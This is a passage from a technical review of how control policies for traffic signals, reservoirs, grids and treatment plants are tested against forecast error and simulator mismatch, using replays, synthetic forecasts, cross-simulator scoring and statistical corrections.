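Their planner chooses the lights' settings by simulating the next 60 seconds. They ran it assuming no new arrivals in that time, with forecast arrivals, and with exact future arrivals. They compared it with fixed timings and with MaxPressure, a rule that responds to the current queues before and after each intersection. The table shows the total time vehicles spent in queues, averaged over the seven days.

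| Controller | Queueing (vehicle-seconds) | Compared with planner without arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 1,069,814 | 25.7% worse |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 0.08% worse |
| Planner without arrivals | 851,022 | – |
| Planner with forecasts | 902,821 | 6.09% worse |
| Planner with exact arrivals | 879,866 | 3.39% worse |

The differences between the three planners are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 7.24% worse to 3.08% better with exact arrivals, and from 12.94% worse to 1.15% better with forecasts. Exact arrivals reduced queues on four of the seven days. Long and colleagues conclude that they found no stable benefit, but they do not claim that forecasts necessarily harm traffic control.

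In an earlier version of the experiment, the controller could call a forecast at the start or in the middle of a minute that already used the complete vehicle count for that minute. With exact arrivals, the planner also counted some vehicles twice, adding them as new arrivals when they were already in the measured queue. Long and colleagues corrected both errors by using the forecast from the previous minute and subtracting the vehicles already observed. Exact arrivals had made queues 4.98% worse in the uncorrected version, so the timing leak does not explain why they did not help.

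The forecasts were reasonable, with an average error about 4% lower than that of historical averages. Intervals designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained 90.7% overall, but only 75.7% when demand turned out to be high. A controller that relied on the overall figure would underestimate the uncertainty in the busiest periods, when queues are most likely to block other roads.

Long and colleagues also tested whether the planner could use information about the future at all. They built an artificial intersection where a known burst of traffic was about to arrive from one direction, and giving the planner the exact arrivals reduced its internal cost by 61.5%. In the Xuancheng network, however, seven of the nine intersections had only one distinct setting, so better information could not change the decision at those seven.

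### Why perfect information is not always an upper bound

The Xuancheng planner's internal model differs from the simulator that scores it. When two streams of traffic compete for the same green light, the model moves both in proportion to their queues, while the simulator lets vehicles through in order of arrival. The planner also keeps one setting for the full 60 seconds, and the objective it minimizes penalizes nearly full roads as well as queues. Exact arrivals reduced the time that roads were at least 80% full from 10.37% to 9.97%, although the interval for this change also includes zero. Long and colleagues consider the model mismatch a plausible cause of the longer queues, but they did not isolate its effect.

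Such a mismatch can make a planner with an exact forecast do worse than an operator with none. For example, a basin needs 20 centimetres of free space before a storm. The planner's model assumes that the outlet lowers the water by 10 centimetres a day, but the real rate is only 5. The planner knows the exact time and size of the storm, so it starts two days ahead, frees only 10 centimetres, and the basin overflows. An operator without a forecast who keeps 20 centimetres free all season loses some water but avoids the flood. The planner relied on the exact forecast and gave up a margin that would have covered the error in its model.

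The 2022 grid study has a similar mismatch. Zhang and colleagues call their planner's score with exact forecasts an upper bound, but the planner used simplified, linear grid equations, and they tested it in a more detailed simulator. In scenarios where voltages went outside their limits, the violations lasted more than 20 times as long under the planner with exact forecasts as under the learned policies.

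The Lake Mendocino poster describes the simulation with observed flows as the maximum possible benefit of the ensemble rule. That interpretation is safer because the rule and the scoring use the same kind of water-balance calculation. However, the maximum applies only to that rule, and a different rule might store more water with the same information.

### Where forecast error costs little

Forecast errors reduce performance less at short lead times because they have less time to grow. In the 2026 grid study, policies that used forecasts one or two hours ahead lost 8 to 12% of their reward as forecasts went from exact to poor, much less than the planner lost. Shorter lead times only help if the controller can act within them. A reservoir that needs a week to make room for a flood can't rely on a two-hour forecast.

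In slow systems, the controller can get a better forecast before an error does much harm. At Lake Mendocino in 1986, the rule could spread releases over seven days and adjust them daily. If the forecast had changed to a weaker storm after two days of releases, the rule could have stopped them and kept most of the water.

Frequent replanning has a similar effect when measurements show what has gone wrong. The traffic controllers could revise their decisions every 30 seconds, and MaxPressure, which uses only current queues, did almost as well as the best planner. But replanning doesn't help much when the earlier decision is hard to reverse. The grid planner recalculated every five minutes and still lost over a third of its reward, because it had to cut off users whose power it had restored. The Tokyo planner recalculated every hour and still ran short of cooling.

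The Venice flood of 8 December 2020 shows the same problem outside a simulation. The operators left the city's storm-surge barriers down because the forecast tide was below the threshold for raising them. The tide rose higher than forecast and flooded the city. With a fixed threshold, a forecast error matters only when the forecast and the actual tide are on opposite sides of it, but then even a small error can leave the barriers in the wrong position.

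## Testing a policy on archived and synthetic forecasts

The loss from forecast error differs so much between systems that an evaluator has to measure it for each policy. The most direct way is to replay past weather and give the policy only the forecasts that operators would have had at the time.

### Replaying the past

A replay needs two separate records: forecasts for the policy, and observed weather for the environment model. It runs as follows:

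1. At the first decision time, the evaluator sets the model's state from the measurements taken at that moment.
2. The policy receives the newest forecast that had reached the operators by then, along with the readings they had.
3. The policy chooses an action.
4. The environment model applies that action, together with the observed inflow, wind or demand, until the next decision time.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat to the end of the record, and the evaluator scores the whole run.

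If a forecast missed a storm, the policy does not release water in advance, and the observed storm then fills the simulated reservoir. After a false alarm, the policy has released water that rain does not replace.

### Timing checks

A replay can still leak information about the future, because data is usually dated by the time it refers to, not by when it first became available.

A forecast is labelled with the start time of the computer run that produced it, but the run and its distribution take time. If a forecast labelled 12:00 reaches operators at 18:00, a decision at 12:00 has to use the previous one. In *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products*, De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026) tested river-flow forecasts for the San Lorenzo River in California from five start dates, and for each date they used only forecasts issued by then. The US National Weather Service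 issues its forecasts hourly, so they kept the newest one available for each hour they wanted to predict. They did not test a control policy, but replaying archived forecasts to test one requires the same rule, preferably with arrival times instead of issue times.

Averages and totals cause a similar problem, because nobody knows them until the interval ends. The daily mean flow for 25 December includes the afternoon, so a policy acting at noon wouldn't have it yet. The Xuancheng traffic study had this type of timing leak. Interpolation can also introduce future data. De Leon and colleagues convert monthly climate indices to daily values, and a mid-month value may depend on the next month's figure.

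Agencies also revise their data. For example, they convert the water level measured by a river gauge to a flow using a formula that they occasionally update, so the flow in today's database may differ from the one operators saw. Reanalyses are an extreme case of revised data. The evaluator should use the first published values for the policy's inputs and the revised values, which are usually more accurate, to drive the environment model. If only revised values survive, the evaluator can partly compensate by adding realistic measurement error to the policy's inputs.

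The last leak comes from settings that the evaluator picked because they worked well in the test period, which carry information from that period into the test. De Leon and colleagues chose one setting of their model, which controls how long the effect of rain and soil moisture lasts, by comparing 40 values on data up to 25 December 2022. Four of their five 28-day test periods fall before that date, and they state that they did not repeat the choice for each start date. This leak probably has a tiny effect, because they chose a single number to fit almost 13,000 days, and the four test periods make up less than 1% of those days. A similar leak would be more serious for a learned policy with thousands of adjustable numbers, or for a safety margin that someone raised after seeing which test storms caused a flood.

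The earlier check, which alters the weather data recorded after a decision, would detect an average over a period that had not ended when the decision was made, but would miss a forecast that arrived too late, a revised reading or a setting tuned on the test period. To find those, the evaluator needs a log of when each item became available and when the researchers made each choice.

### Archived forecasts and hindcasts

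Archived operational forecasts are the ones operators received, so they include the real errors and any corrections by human forecasters. But the systems that produce them keep changing. A ten-year archive may contain several versions of a weather model, and a policy trained on the whole archive learns an average level of reliability that doesn't match any single version.

Assembling such an archive also takes a lot of work. De Leon and colleagues rebuilt a separate dataset for each of their five start dates, matching the versions of the forecasts and of the historical reconstructions used to correct them. They describe this as the main practical obstacle to testing more dates. Five dates are few, given how much the results varied. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error for a single-valued forecast. For uncorrected forecasts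 from GloFAS, a global flood-forecasting system, the CRPS was nine times as high for the worst start date as for the best.

Hindcasts avoid changes in model version. *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts* (Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) uses hindcasts for five Californian reservoirs from October 1990 to August 2019. Each day's hindcast contains about 40 possible inflow sequences for the next 15 days. Hindcasts typically cover only the past 30 to 40 years, and they contain only one series of successive forecasts for each flood, although slightly different weather observations could have produced a different series.

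These forecasts also leave out the adjustments that human forecasters make. Reservoir operators told Brodeur and colleagues that they need test forecasts with these adjustments, because they work with adjusted forecasts. The adjustments may not help a particular policy. If a forecaster raises the predicted inflow before a big storm, the policy would release more water, which could prevent a flood or waste the water.

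Archived river forecasts also reflect how people ran the dams at the time. If the policy under test controls one of those dams, its releases will differ from the historical ones, and the archived forecasts for points downstream will be wrong for the simulation. Forecasts of natural inflow avoid this problem.

An evaluator can train a policy on hindcasts, which cover more storms, and then test it on the most recent years of the archive, which contain the forecasts that operators now receive. This test will include few floods, but it can show whether the policy behaves very differently with real forecasts.

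### When the forecasting system changes

A forecasting centre may replace its system several times during the life of a dam. A policy tested on the old forecasts then receives forecasts with different errors, and can perform worse even if the new forecasts are just as good overall.

In the earlier example of an operator matching releases to inflow, with a forecast error of 10, the best policy moved the release 80% of the way from the average inflow to the forecast, and its expected loss was 80. Suppose the new system contains the same information, but the provider has already shrunk its forecasts towards the average. The best policy would now use them unchanged, and its expected loss would still be 80. The old policy would shrink them a second time, and its expected loss would rise to about 93.

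The spread of an ensemble can also change a policy's decisions. Suppose a rule triggers a release of water when more than 20% of the sequences exceed a storage limit, and the sequences end an average of 5 units below that limit. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, 31% exceed the limit and the rule triggers a release. If a new forecast system reduces the standard deviation to 5 units, only 16% exceed it and there is no release. Holding the water is right if the new system is more accurate, but dangerous if it understates the uncertainty.

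Machine learning makes such changes more likely. Brodeur and colleagues note that it is improving conventional weather forecasts, and that hydrological ensemble systems based on it are available or in development. Hindcasts from a learned weather model need an extra check, because the model may have trained on the weather it is supposed to predict. If its training data include January 1997, its hindcast for a flood that month is not a fair test, even if it receives only observations from before the flood. Fair tests must use years left out of training, and there may be few such years.

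Record-breaking storms need a separate check because they are larger than any in the training data. Before switching to a new forecasting system, an operator can ask the provider for its scores on such storms, then replay the policy with the new system's forecasts. If those forecasts cover only a few years, the operator can keep using the old ones as the policy's input while collecting more from the new system.

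### How to make a synthetic forecast

Synthetic forecasts can fill some of the gaps in the record. A statistical generator takes a series of flows and produces many forecasts that could plausibly have preceded them. The flows may have been observed in years before the hindcasts begin or simulated for a future climate.

The generator uses the flows that followed each forecast date, which must be withheld from the policy. This is legitimate as long as the synthetic forecasts are as inaccurate as real ones. If they are too accurate, the test becomes closer to one with perfect foresight.

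Brodeur and colleagues compared two generators. The older one, published in 2024, is a statistical model of the errors in the hindcasts. They call it syn-M1. It works roughly like this:

1. It calculates the hindcast errors for every site, lead time and ensemble member.
2. It rescales the errors, because they tend to be larger when the flow is high.
3. It separates the part of each error that persists from previous days from the part that is new.
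4. It fits a skewed probability distribution to the new part, since large errors are more common than a normal distribution would allow.
5. It draws fresh values from that distribution, arranged so that errors at different sites and lead times vary together as they did in the hindcasts.
6. It reverses the earlier steps to turn these values into forecasts for the chosen flows.

Each month has its own version of the model because winter and summer errors differ. The computing load limits how many sites, lead times and ensemble members the generator can handle together.

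The newer method, syn-M2, reuses whole forecasts from the hindcast period. To create a forecast for a given day, it takes the observed flows over the following 15 days, a series known as a *hydrograph*. It finds the 30 most similar hydrographs in the hindcast period, draws one of them, and takes the ensemble forecast issued at its start. When the two periods overlap, it may not draw the same date. It then scales the forecast to the size of the new event:

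synthetic forecast = smaller of (new observed flow ÷ old observed flow, cap) × old forecast

The generator applies this to each ensemble member on each of the 15 days. The published formula has "max" where this version has "smaller of", but its accompanying text clearly describes an upper limit.

For example, suppose the flow on one day of the old event was 400 cubic metres per second, and three members of its forecast were 200, 300 and 500. Their average of 333 was 17% too low. The flow on the corresponding day of the new event was 600, so the ratio is 1.5. If the cap is above 1.5, the synthetic members are 300, 450 and 750. Their average of 500 is also 17% too low, and their spread is 1.5 times as large.

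The ratio is capped for two reasons. First, it can become very large when the old flow was close to zero. An old flow of 0.1 and a new flow of 5 would give a ratio of 50 and turn a forecast of 3 into 150. Second, real forecasts tend to underestimate large floods many days ahead. The most similar old event is often smaller, so its forecast was less far off, and scaling it up in full would make the synthetic forecast more accurate than a real one.

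The cap therefore falls as the lead time grows and is lower for small flows. In the example, a cap of 1.2 changes the members to 240, 360 and 600. Their average is 400, 33% below the observed flow instead of 17%. Brodeur and colleagues chose the five numbers that define the cap so that the synthetic forecasts had about the same CRPS as the hindcasts for the highest 1% of flows.

Scaling assumes that forecast errors grow in proportion to the flood. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence against this within the hindcast period, but they could not confirm it for floods larger than any in that period. The method also needs a long hindcast record. In earlier work on synthetic forecasts, performance began to decline with fewer than 15 years of hindcasts and was much worse with fewer than five.

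### Judging synthetic forecasts by what the reservoir does

Researchers usually check synthetic forecasts by comparing their statistics with those of the hindcasts, such as the average error and how well the spread matches that error. A reservoir responds to combinations of forecasts over many days, so two sets of forecasts with similar statistics can lead to different releases. Brodeur and colleagues found that their 2024 generator did reasonably well on forecast statistics, but operating a simulated reservoir with its forecasts revealed weaknesses that those statistics had not shown.

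Their 2025 study turns this into a formal test. They simulate a reservoir once with the real hindcasts and 100 times with different synthetic forecasts for the same years. If the synthetic forecasts are realistic, the storage and releases in the hindcast run should look like a random draw from those in the other 100 runs.

On each day, the evaluator counts how many of the 100 synthetic runs have less water in storage than the hindcast run. Over many days, each count from 0 to 100 should occur about equally often. If the hindcast run has less water than all the synthetic runs before most floods, the synthetic forecasts are making the policy release too little in advance. The evaluator also checks that, on days when the policy makes a large release in 30 of the synthetic runs, it makes one in the hindcast run about 30% of the time. A third check compares the lead times of the forecasts that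 trigger releases.

Agreement on these checks is weaker evidence than it would be if the days were independent. The highest 1% of inflows at each site covers about 100 days, but many of those days belong to the same storms. Storage also changes slowly, so results on successive days are largely the same.

### Results from five Californian reservoirs

The five sites differ in climate, size and how quickly they can release water. The last column of the table shows how long a full reservoir would take to empty at the maximum safe release if no water came in.

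| Site | Capacity (million m³) | Maximum safe release (m³/s) | Days to empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oroville Dam | 4,347 | 4,248 | 11.8 |
| New Bullards Bar Dam | 1,198 | 1,950 | 7.1 |
| New Hogan Lake | 391 | 269 | 16.8 |
| Lake Mendocino | 144 | 113 | 14.7 |
| Prado Dam | 213 | 283 | 8.7 |

Brodeur and colleagues simulated each reservoir with its normal release limit and with two tighter ones, which gave 15 cases. The release rule is a simplified version of the ensemble rule for Lake Mendocino. A search algorithm, not reinforcement learning, tuned its five parameters in 10,000 trials on the hindcasts, so the rule could overfit in much the same way as a learned policy.

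At Oroville, the tuned rule acts if at least one ensemble member exceeds the storage limit one or two days ahead. Six days ahead, it requires at least 40% of the members to exceed the limit, and it does not act on forecasts nine or more days ahead. With the hindcasts, the reservoir stayed nearly full on average and never spilled. The release that was exceeded on 1% of days was 1,170 cubic metres per second, compared with 3,373 under a rule without forecasts.

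The flood of January 1997, the largest on record there, shows how much this result depended on one sequence of forecasts. With the hindcasts, the rule began releasing water about seven days before the peak and made just enough room for the floodwater. With synthetic forecasts of the same flood, the reservoir spilled in all 100 runs with the older generator and in 38 of 100 with the newer one.

The older generator's result is not credible, because the hindcast run drew the reservoir down further than any of that generator's 100 runs did. The hindcast run falls within the range of the newer generator's runs, so those 38 spills are a more serious warning. They show that a rule with a perfect record on the forecasts used to tune it can fail when equally plausible forecasts precede the same flood. They don't mean that Oroville has a 38% chance of spilling in such a flood, because the generator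 is imperfect and the simulated reservoir had no space reserved for floods, a deliberately risky choice.

The newer generator had already scored better on forecast statistics for the largest inflows at Oroville. On the other 99% of days, both generators' forecasts were slightly more accurate than the hindcasts, and CRPS gave little reason to prefer either. The reservoir simulations showed a clear difference between the generators, but also a fault in both. In late December 1996, the hindcasts seem to have predicted an inflow peak that did not arrive as forecast, and the rule drew the reservoir down. Few or none of the synthetic runs reproduced this drawdown. False alarms waste water, but they can also leave useful space for the next storm.

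Across the 15 cases, the newer generator matched the hindcast runs better overall. The older one sometimes did better on individual measures, such as the lead times of releases at New Bullards Bar, but it did very poorly at Prado Dam and New Hogan Lake, where flows rise and fall quickly. Brodeur and colleagues generated all the synthetic forecasts for years they had not used to fit the generators, so neither generator could do well by memorising those years. However, they tested only one type of release rule and only reservoir inflows, not flows in the rivers downstream. Another policy might respond to features of the forecasts that this rule ignores, so it would need its own test.

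### The balloon controller of 2020

Loon, a company that provided internet access from high-altitude balloons, was early to train a control policy in simulated winds and then fly it in real ones. A balloon steers only by moving up or down to find a wind in a useful direction. It measures the wind only where it flies and relies elsewhere on forecasts, which are not always accurate (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

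The policy learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight in Loon's own simulator. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, does not describe the simulator's winds, but related work shows how the company and its partners approached the problem. Rhodes and Candido (2020), in the Loon patent *Systems and methods for simulating wind noise models*, describe simulating flights by combining wind noise with a smooth wind model based on prevailing wind patterns. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* describes a later public simulator that generates winds with a neural network trained on historical data and then applies a noise model. By adding noise, researchers can make the wind differ from the forecast in training. The differences should vary gradually with place and time, because a balloon can drift for hours in the same badly forecast wind.

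Loon then tested the policy in flight. In July 2019, one balloon with a learned controller flew over Peru near another with the existing controller, and the balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. A single pair of balloons is weak evidence, since one may have met better winds. The second test, over the Pacific, lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours, or about three balloons in the air at a time. The goal was to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point where the existing controller was known to work very well. Candido reports that the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations, with a separate safety layer around it.

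These flights tested the combined effect of forecast error and simulator error, which a computer replay cannot do. They were possible because Loon had several balloons to compare and because a balloon that drifted out of range could usually try again. A dam operator has one reservoir and may wait decades for a flood large enough to test the policy.

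## Testing the environment model and the strength of the evidence

An operator who cannot try a policy on a real flood has to rely on a model, so the evidence for the policy is only as strong as the tests the model has passed. The table lists five such tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | Start the model from each measured state and compare its next value with the next measurement | Small biases that add up over a run |
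| Long rollout | Start the model once, supply the recorded actions and inputs, and compare the whole run with the record | Wrong responses to actions that operators did not take |
| Held-out conditions | Leave certain conditions, such as the wettest years, out of the fitting and run the model on them | Wrong responses to new actions, if operators followed the same rules in those years |
| Held-out interventions | Leave out periods when operators did something unusual, such as closing a gate for repairs, and predict them | Unrecorded reasons for the intervention that also affected the outcome |
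| Real runs of the policy | Compare predictions with measurements while the policy controls the system | Conditions that did not occur during those runs |

In the third and fourth tests, the evaluator should hold out whole storms or seasons. If the evaluator instead holds out single ten-minute steps picked at random, the training data will include the steps just before and after each one, and the model can do well by interpolating between them.

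Interventions are most informative when their timing is random, because other causes are then unlikely to explain the response. For example, the Avedøre model makes the odd prediction that more oxygen raises ammonium. To test this, the plant could raise its oxygen setpoint slightly on randomly chosen afternoons and compare the ammonium with that on other afternoons.

### A simulator checked against deployed policies

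One comparison with real runs comes from retail inventory, not infrastructure. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) examined two ordering policies that a large retailer had deployed, one of them trained by reinforcement learning. Stock is tracked much like water in a reservoir, rising with deliveries and falling with sales. Their simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times and calculates the orders and stock levels that result from the policy.

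For the learned policy, simulated and actual deliveries of each product in each week had an R² of 0.47 when the simulator was restarted from the real stock every week, where 1 means perfect agreement. R² fell to 0.12 when the simulator was started once and left to run. Agreement on stock levels remained high, at 0.81 and 0.87, so a model can predict one variable well over a long rollout while predicting another poorly.

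Replaying recorded demand is valid only if the policy doesn't influence demand. The retailer had assigned products to the learned policy at random, which made it possible to test this assumption. Prices and costs were about the same for products under the old and learned policies, but demand and delivery times differed slightly, so the assumption held only approximately. Rain on a reservoir would easily satisfy the same assumption, but inflow from an upstream dam might not if the dam's operators respond to the level of the lake below.

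Wang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a forecaster of total deliveries under each policy, with only data from before the test period, and compared its forecasts with actual deliveries. For comparison, they trained the same type of forecaster on real records from earlier policies. In the first deployment, average errors were 12 to 15% with the simulator and 15 to 16% with the old records, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the second, errors were 9 to 15% with the simulator and 25 to 28% with the old records, a clear advantage for simulating the new policy, though that deployment lasted only three months.

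The result is encouraging for simulation in general, but it does not carry over directly to a flood gate. The totals covered about 20,000 products in one deployment and 100,000 in the other, so many individual errors cancelled out. A reservoir is a single system, so an error in its simulated level is not offset by errors elsewhere.

### Scoring a policy in a second simulator

Few dam or grid operators have real runs to compare with, so researchers often use *cross-simulator testing* instead, training a policy in one simulator and scoring it in another.

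The second simulator may be a more detailed version of the first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems*, Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar (2026) train policies in fast surrogates of a small test grid and score them in the original simulator after each training update. They warn that a surrogate with a good R² may still misrepresent the physics. Their check covers only errors introduced by the surrogate, not those already in the original simulator.

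A second simulator, written by different people using different equations, can also expose faults in the original, provided it doesn't share them. Two models of Ringkøbing Fjord that both used the Coastal Authority's formula for gate flow could both compute the same wrong outflow. If two simulators give different results, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for traffic lights, applied the idea systematically. They trained controllers in a simulator called CityFlow and scored them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real streets. Their ten road networks, with 1 to 16 sets of lights each, represent five places in the United States, Germany and China. They introduced four kinds of difference between the simulators, in 33 settings:

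- **Observation:** sensors are noisy, fail, or detect vehicles only close to the stop line.
- **Action:** signals change 20 to 60 seconds after the controller's command, or traffic rules forbid some changes.
- **Transition:** vehicles accelerate and brake differently from those in training, as in rain or snow.
- **Reward:** the city's objective differs from the one used in training, for example by including emissions or near-collisions.

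Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 methods for reducing the losses caused by differences between the training simulator and SUMO, using two learned controllers and 3,760 runs. Before introducing these differences, they calibrated the simulators to each other. Average travel times were still longer in SUMO in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 19 seconds, with a median of 9 seconds, so the training simulator remained consistently optimistic. The largest relative gap was 32%, at one intersection in Cologne. The researchers had also picked versions of the controllers whose results matched well in both simulators, and other versions might have differed more.

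The effects of the added differences varied greatly between road networks. The table shows how much longer the average trip took in SUMO than in the training simulator when sensor readings had random noise with a standard deviation of 10. It compares results for one of the controllers with no remedy, with training on random sensor errors (*domain randomization*), and with a neural network that estimates the true reading from the noisy one.

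| Network | No remedy (s) | Training with random errors (s) | Estimating the true reading (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 intersection | 1,330.6 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 intersections | 422.5 | 79.0 | 151.5 |
| Tempe, 16 intersections | 163.7 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| Cologne, 1 intersection | 16.6 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 intersection | 12.4 | 55.1 | 22.4 |

In Bullhead City, noise lengthened the average trip from about 2 minutes to 24, and both remedies removed nearly all the increase. At the single Ingolstadt intersection, where traffic was lightest, both remedies made trips longer.

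Delayed signals caused the largest typical losses, but methods that predict the traffic at the moment the signal will change recovered most of what was lost. No method helped in every case against sensor errors, changed driving behaviour or a changed objective. Methods that estimate what has changed tended to do better than methods that train a policy to ignore the change, though Al Rafi and colleagues note exceptions.

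The comparison favored most of the remedies, because the result for each of these is the average of its best five evaluations out of as many as 100 in SUMO, while the controller without a remedy was evaluated only once. A city couldn't choose the best version of a controller this way without trying them all on its streets. The evidence that remedies did harm in some cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped slightly in others. Each run also used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, so small differences may not recur with another seed.

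SUMO is only a proxy for a real city. Al Rafi and colleagues chose most of the errors and usually introduced one kind at a time, whereas a model of a real city would have several kinds of unknown error at once. The two simulators share road layouts, demand and signal settings, so a mistake in the demand data would affect both equally. Neither includes pedestrians. SUMO also turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, so the researchers counted near-collisions instead of crashes.

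The score can be wrong too. An early version of their fairness measure rated gridlock highly because all approaches to the intersection were served equally badly. They corrected it by adding a penalty for waiting time.

### A physical test bench

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, used hardware instead of a second simulator. In their test bench, a camera films a video game on a screen, and a controller plays the game through a device that imitates a keyboard. The parts, excluding two computers, cost less than $400, and a bad decision harms nobody.

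The bench restores two difficulties that the simulated game leaves out. The camera image has blur, reflections and flicker, and the game continues while the controller is deciding, whereas the simulator waits for each action. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent trained in simulation lost 1,160% relative to human-level performance when moved to the bench. The loss can exceed 100% presumably because it is expressed as a percentage of the human score, and an agent may score many times that in simulation. An agent trained on the bench itself reached about 49% of human-level performance after 10 million steps.

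Those percentages don't indicate how large the gap would be at a pump or a dam. The bench is more useful for showing that timing and sensing alone can ruin a policy's performance. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to a sea gate that moves every ten minutes, but it matters more in a power grid, where, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an agent that ignores the switching delays of circuit breakers could cause a short circuit.

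### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

A small number of real runs can correct the score from a much larger number of simulated ones. Suppose a utility simulates a pumping policy on 1,000 days to estimate its average daily electricity use, and gets 100 units. It then runs the policy at the station on 25 other days, chosen at random from the same kinds of conditions, and simulates the policy on those 25 days using their recorded inflow. These are *paired runs*. The real average is 112 units and the simulated average is 104, so the simulated average for those days is 8 units too low.

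corrected average = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) on the paired days = 100 + 8 = 108

The real average of 112 was too high because those 25 days happened to be busier than usual, as the simulator's figure of 104 indicates. The correction removes both the effect of the busier days and the simulator's bias.

The gain in precision depends on how strongly the real and simulated results are correlated. Suppose both vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 and have a correlation of 0.9. With 25 real days, the standard error of the real average alone is 20 ÷ √25 = 4. The differences between paired real and simulated results have a standard deviation of 8.9, and the standard error of the corrected average is 1.9. The utility would need about 111 real days to get the same precision without a simulator.

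With a poor simulator the full correction can do harm. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the corrected average is 4.8, worse than using the real days alone. The remedy is to use the simulator only as much as it deserves, with a weight b:

corrected average = real average + b × (simulated average over 1,000 days − simulated average over the paired days)

Statisticians call the simulated result a *control variate*. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, 112 + (100 − 104) = 108, and a weight of 0 applies no correction from the simulator.

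| Correlation | Real days only | Full correction (b = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 (b = 0.88) |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 (b = 0.29) |

*Prediction-powered inference* extends this calculation to confidence intervals. With enough randomly chosen real runs, the interval is valid even if the simulator is bad, though it will be wide. The runs must be chosen at random because a utility that tries the policy only on dry days learns the simulator's error only for dry days.

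Wang and colleagues used a related correction for the retailer's forecasts. After four weeks of real deliveries, they fitted a straight line relating forecasts to outcomes, then refitted it each week. In the second deployment, this reduced the average error of forecasts three weeks ahead from 9.4% to 6.9%. The correction helped less or not at all in some other cases.

Real data can also correct the simulator. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) describe a method with two learned models in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*. The first, fitted to real runs, predicts the next real state after the policy's action. The second finds an action that would bring the simulator to that state. During training, the simulator carries out this substitute action, so the policy learns from a response closer to the real one. In Sim2Signal, the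 basic version of the method recovered almost none of the lost performance when vehicles behaved differently from those in training, but it helped when traffic rules restricted signal changes.

None of these corrections helps much with rare floods. If neither the 25 real days nor their simulated copies include a flood, every difference in flood counts is zero, and the corrected flood rate is the same as the simulator's own estimate.

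### A decision layer that can refuse a plan

An operator can also check each proposed plan before acting on it. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, built a decision layer for this purpose around a learned model of a treatment plant. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model simulates the plan and predicts whether nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, stays below a limit.
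2. A *support check* measures how unfamiliar the plan is. It finds the ten past periods with the most similar recent conditions, then combines the distance to those conditions (35% of the score) with the distance between the proposed plan and what operators did in those periods (65%).
3. The model simulates the plan again in separate segments, cut at the moments when the controls or the inflow change most.
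4. If the single run stays below the limit but a segmented run exceeds it, the layer rejects the plan and reports the cut that exposed the problem.

The layer normally gives no approval to a plan that is too unfamiliar (*abstention*), but it can reopen the plan if its segmented runs agree closely. As written, the published rule for reopening requires the plan to meet the same familiarity limit it has just failed, so the version Simethy and colleagues tested must have been looser.

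The thresholds are based on *conformal risk control*, which uses held-out data to keep the expected rate of some error below a target. In the simplest version, with 64 held-out scores and a target of 10%, the threshold is the 59th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 64, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 65th, so it has a 6 in 65 chance, or 9.2%, of exceeding the threshold.

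The thresholds in the decision layer guarantee only a limit on how often it flags an ordinary plan as unusual, not on the share of approved plans that turn out to be unsafe. The guarantee no longer holds when new plans come from a different source, such as a learned policy that departs from past operation.

Simethy and colleagues first tested the layer on records from two Danish plants. At Avedøre, the support check alone approved 17 of 64 cases in which the measured outcome was unsafe. Adding the segmented runs reduced this to 3, but the published costs imply that it also caused 27 unnecessary refusals. The outcomes are real, but they cover only actions that operators had taken.

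To test other plans, they used Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2 (BSM2), a standard physics-based simulator of a treatment plant, as the truth. They focused on plans that save energy by supplying less oxygen, which risks more nitrous oxide. In one example with a limit of 0.0465, the learned model predicted a peak of 0.0426 in a single run, but 0.0549 when they cut the run at a change in aeration. The peak in BSM2 was 0.0599, which is above the limit, so it was correct to refuse the plan.

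The learned model had approved 187 plans that exceeded the limit in BSM2 and 653 that did not. The table shows how many plans in each group the segmented runs stopped.

| Where the run is cut | Unsafe plans stopped (of 187) | Safe plans stopped (of 653) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the middle | 20 | 9 |
| At random moments | 19 | 6 |
| At the largest changes in controls or inflow | 93 | 16 |
| Wherever a search finds the worst result | 130 | 20 |

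Random cuts did no better than a single cut in the middle, so the improvement comes from cutting where something changes. The 95% interval for the share of unsafe plans that were stopped is 42 to 57%. This is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 187 cases were independent, although they come from repeated runs with 16 random seeds.

Before the check, 187 of the 840 approved plans (22%) were unsafe. With the check, the layer would still approve 94 unsafe plans and 637 safe ones, so 13% of its approvals would be wrong. Even with the most thorough search, 8% would be wrong. These shares come from a deliberately risky set of plans and do not describe everyday operation, but an operator could not tell which approvals were wrong.

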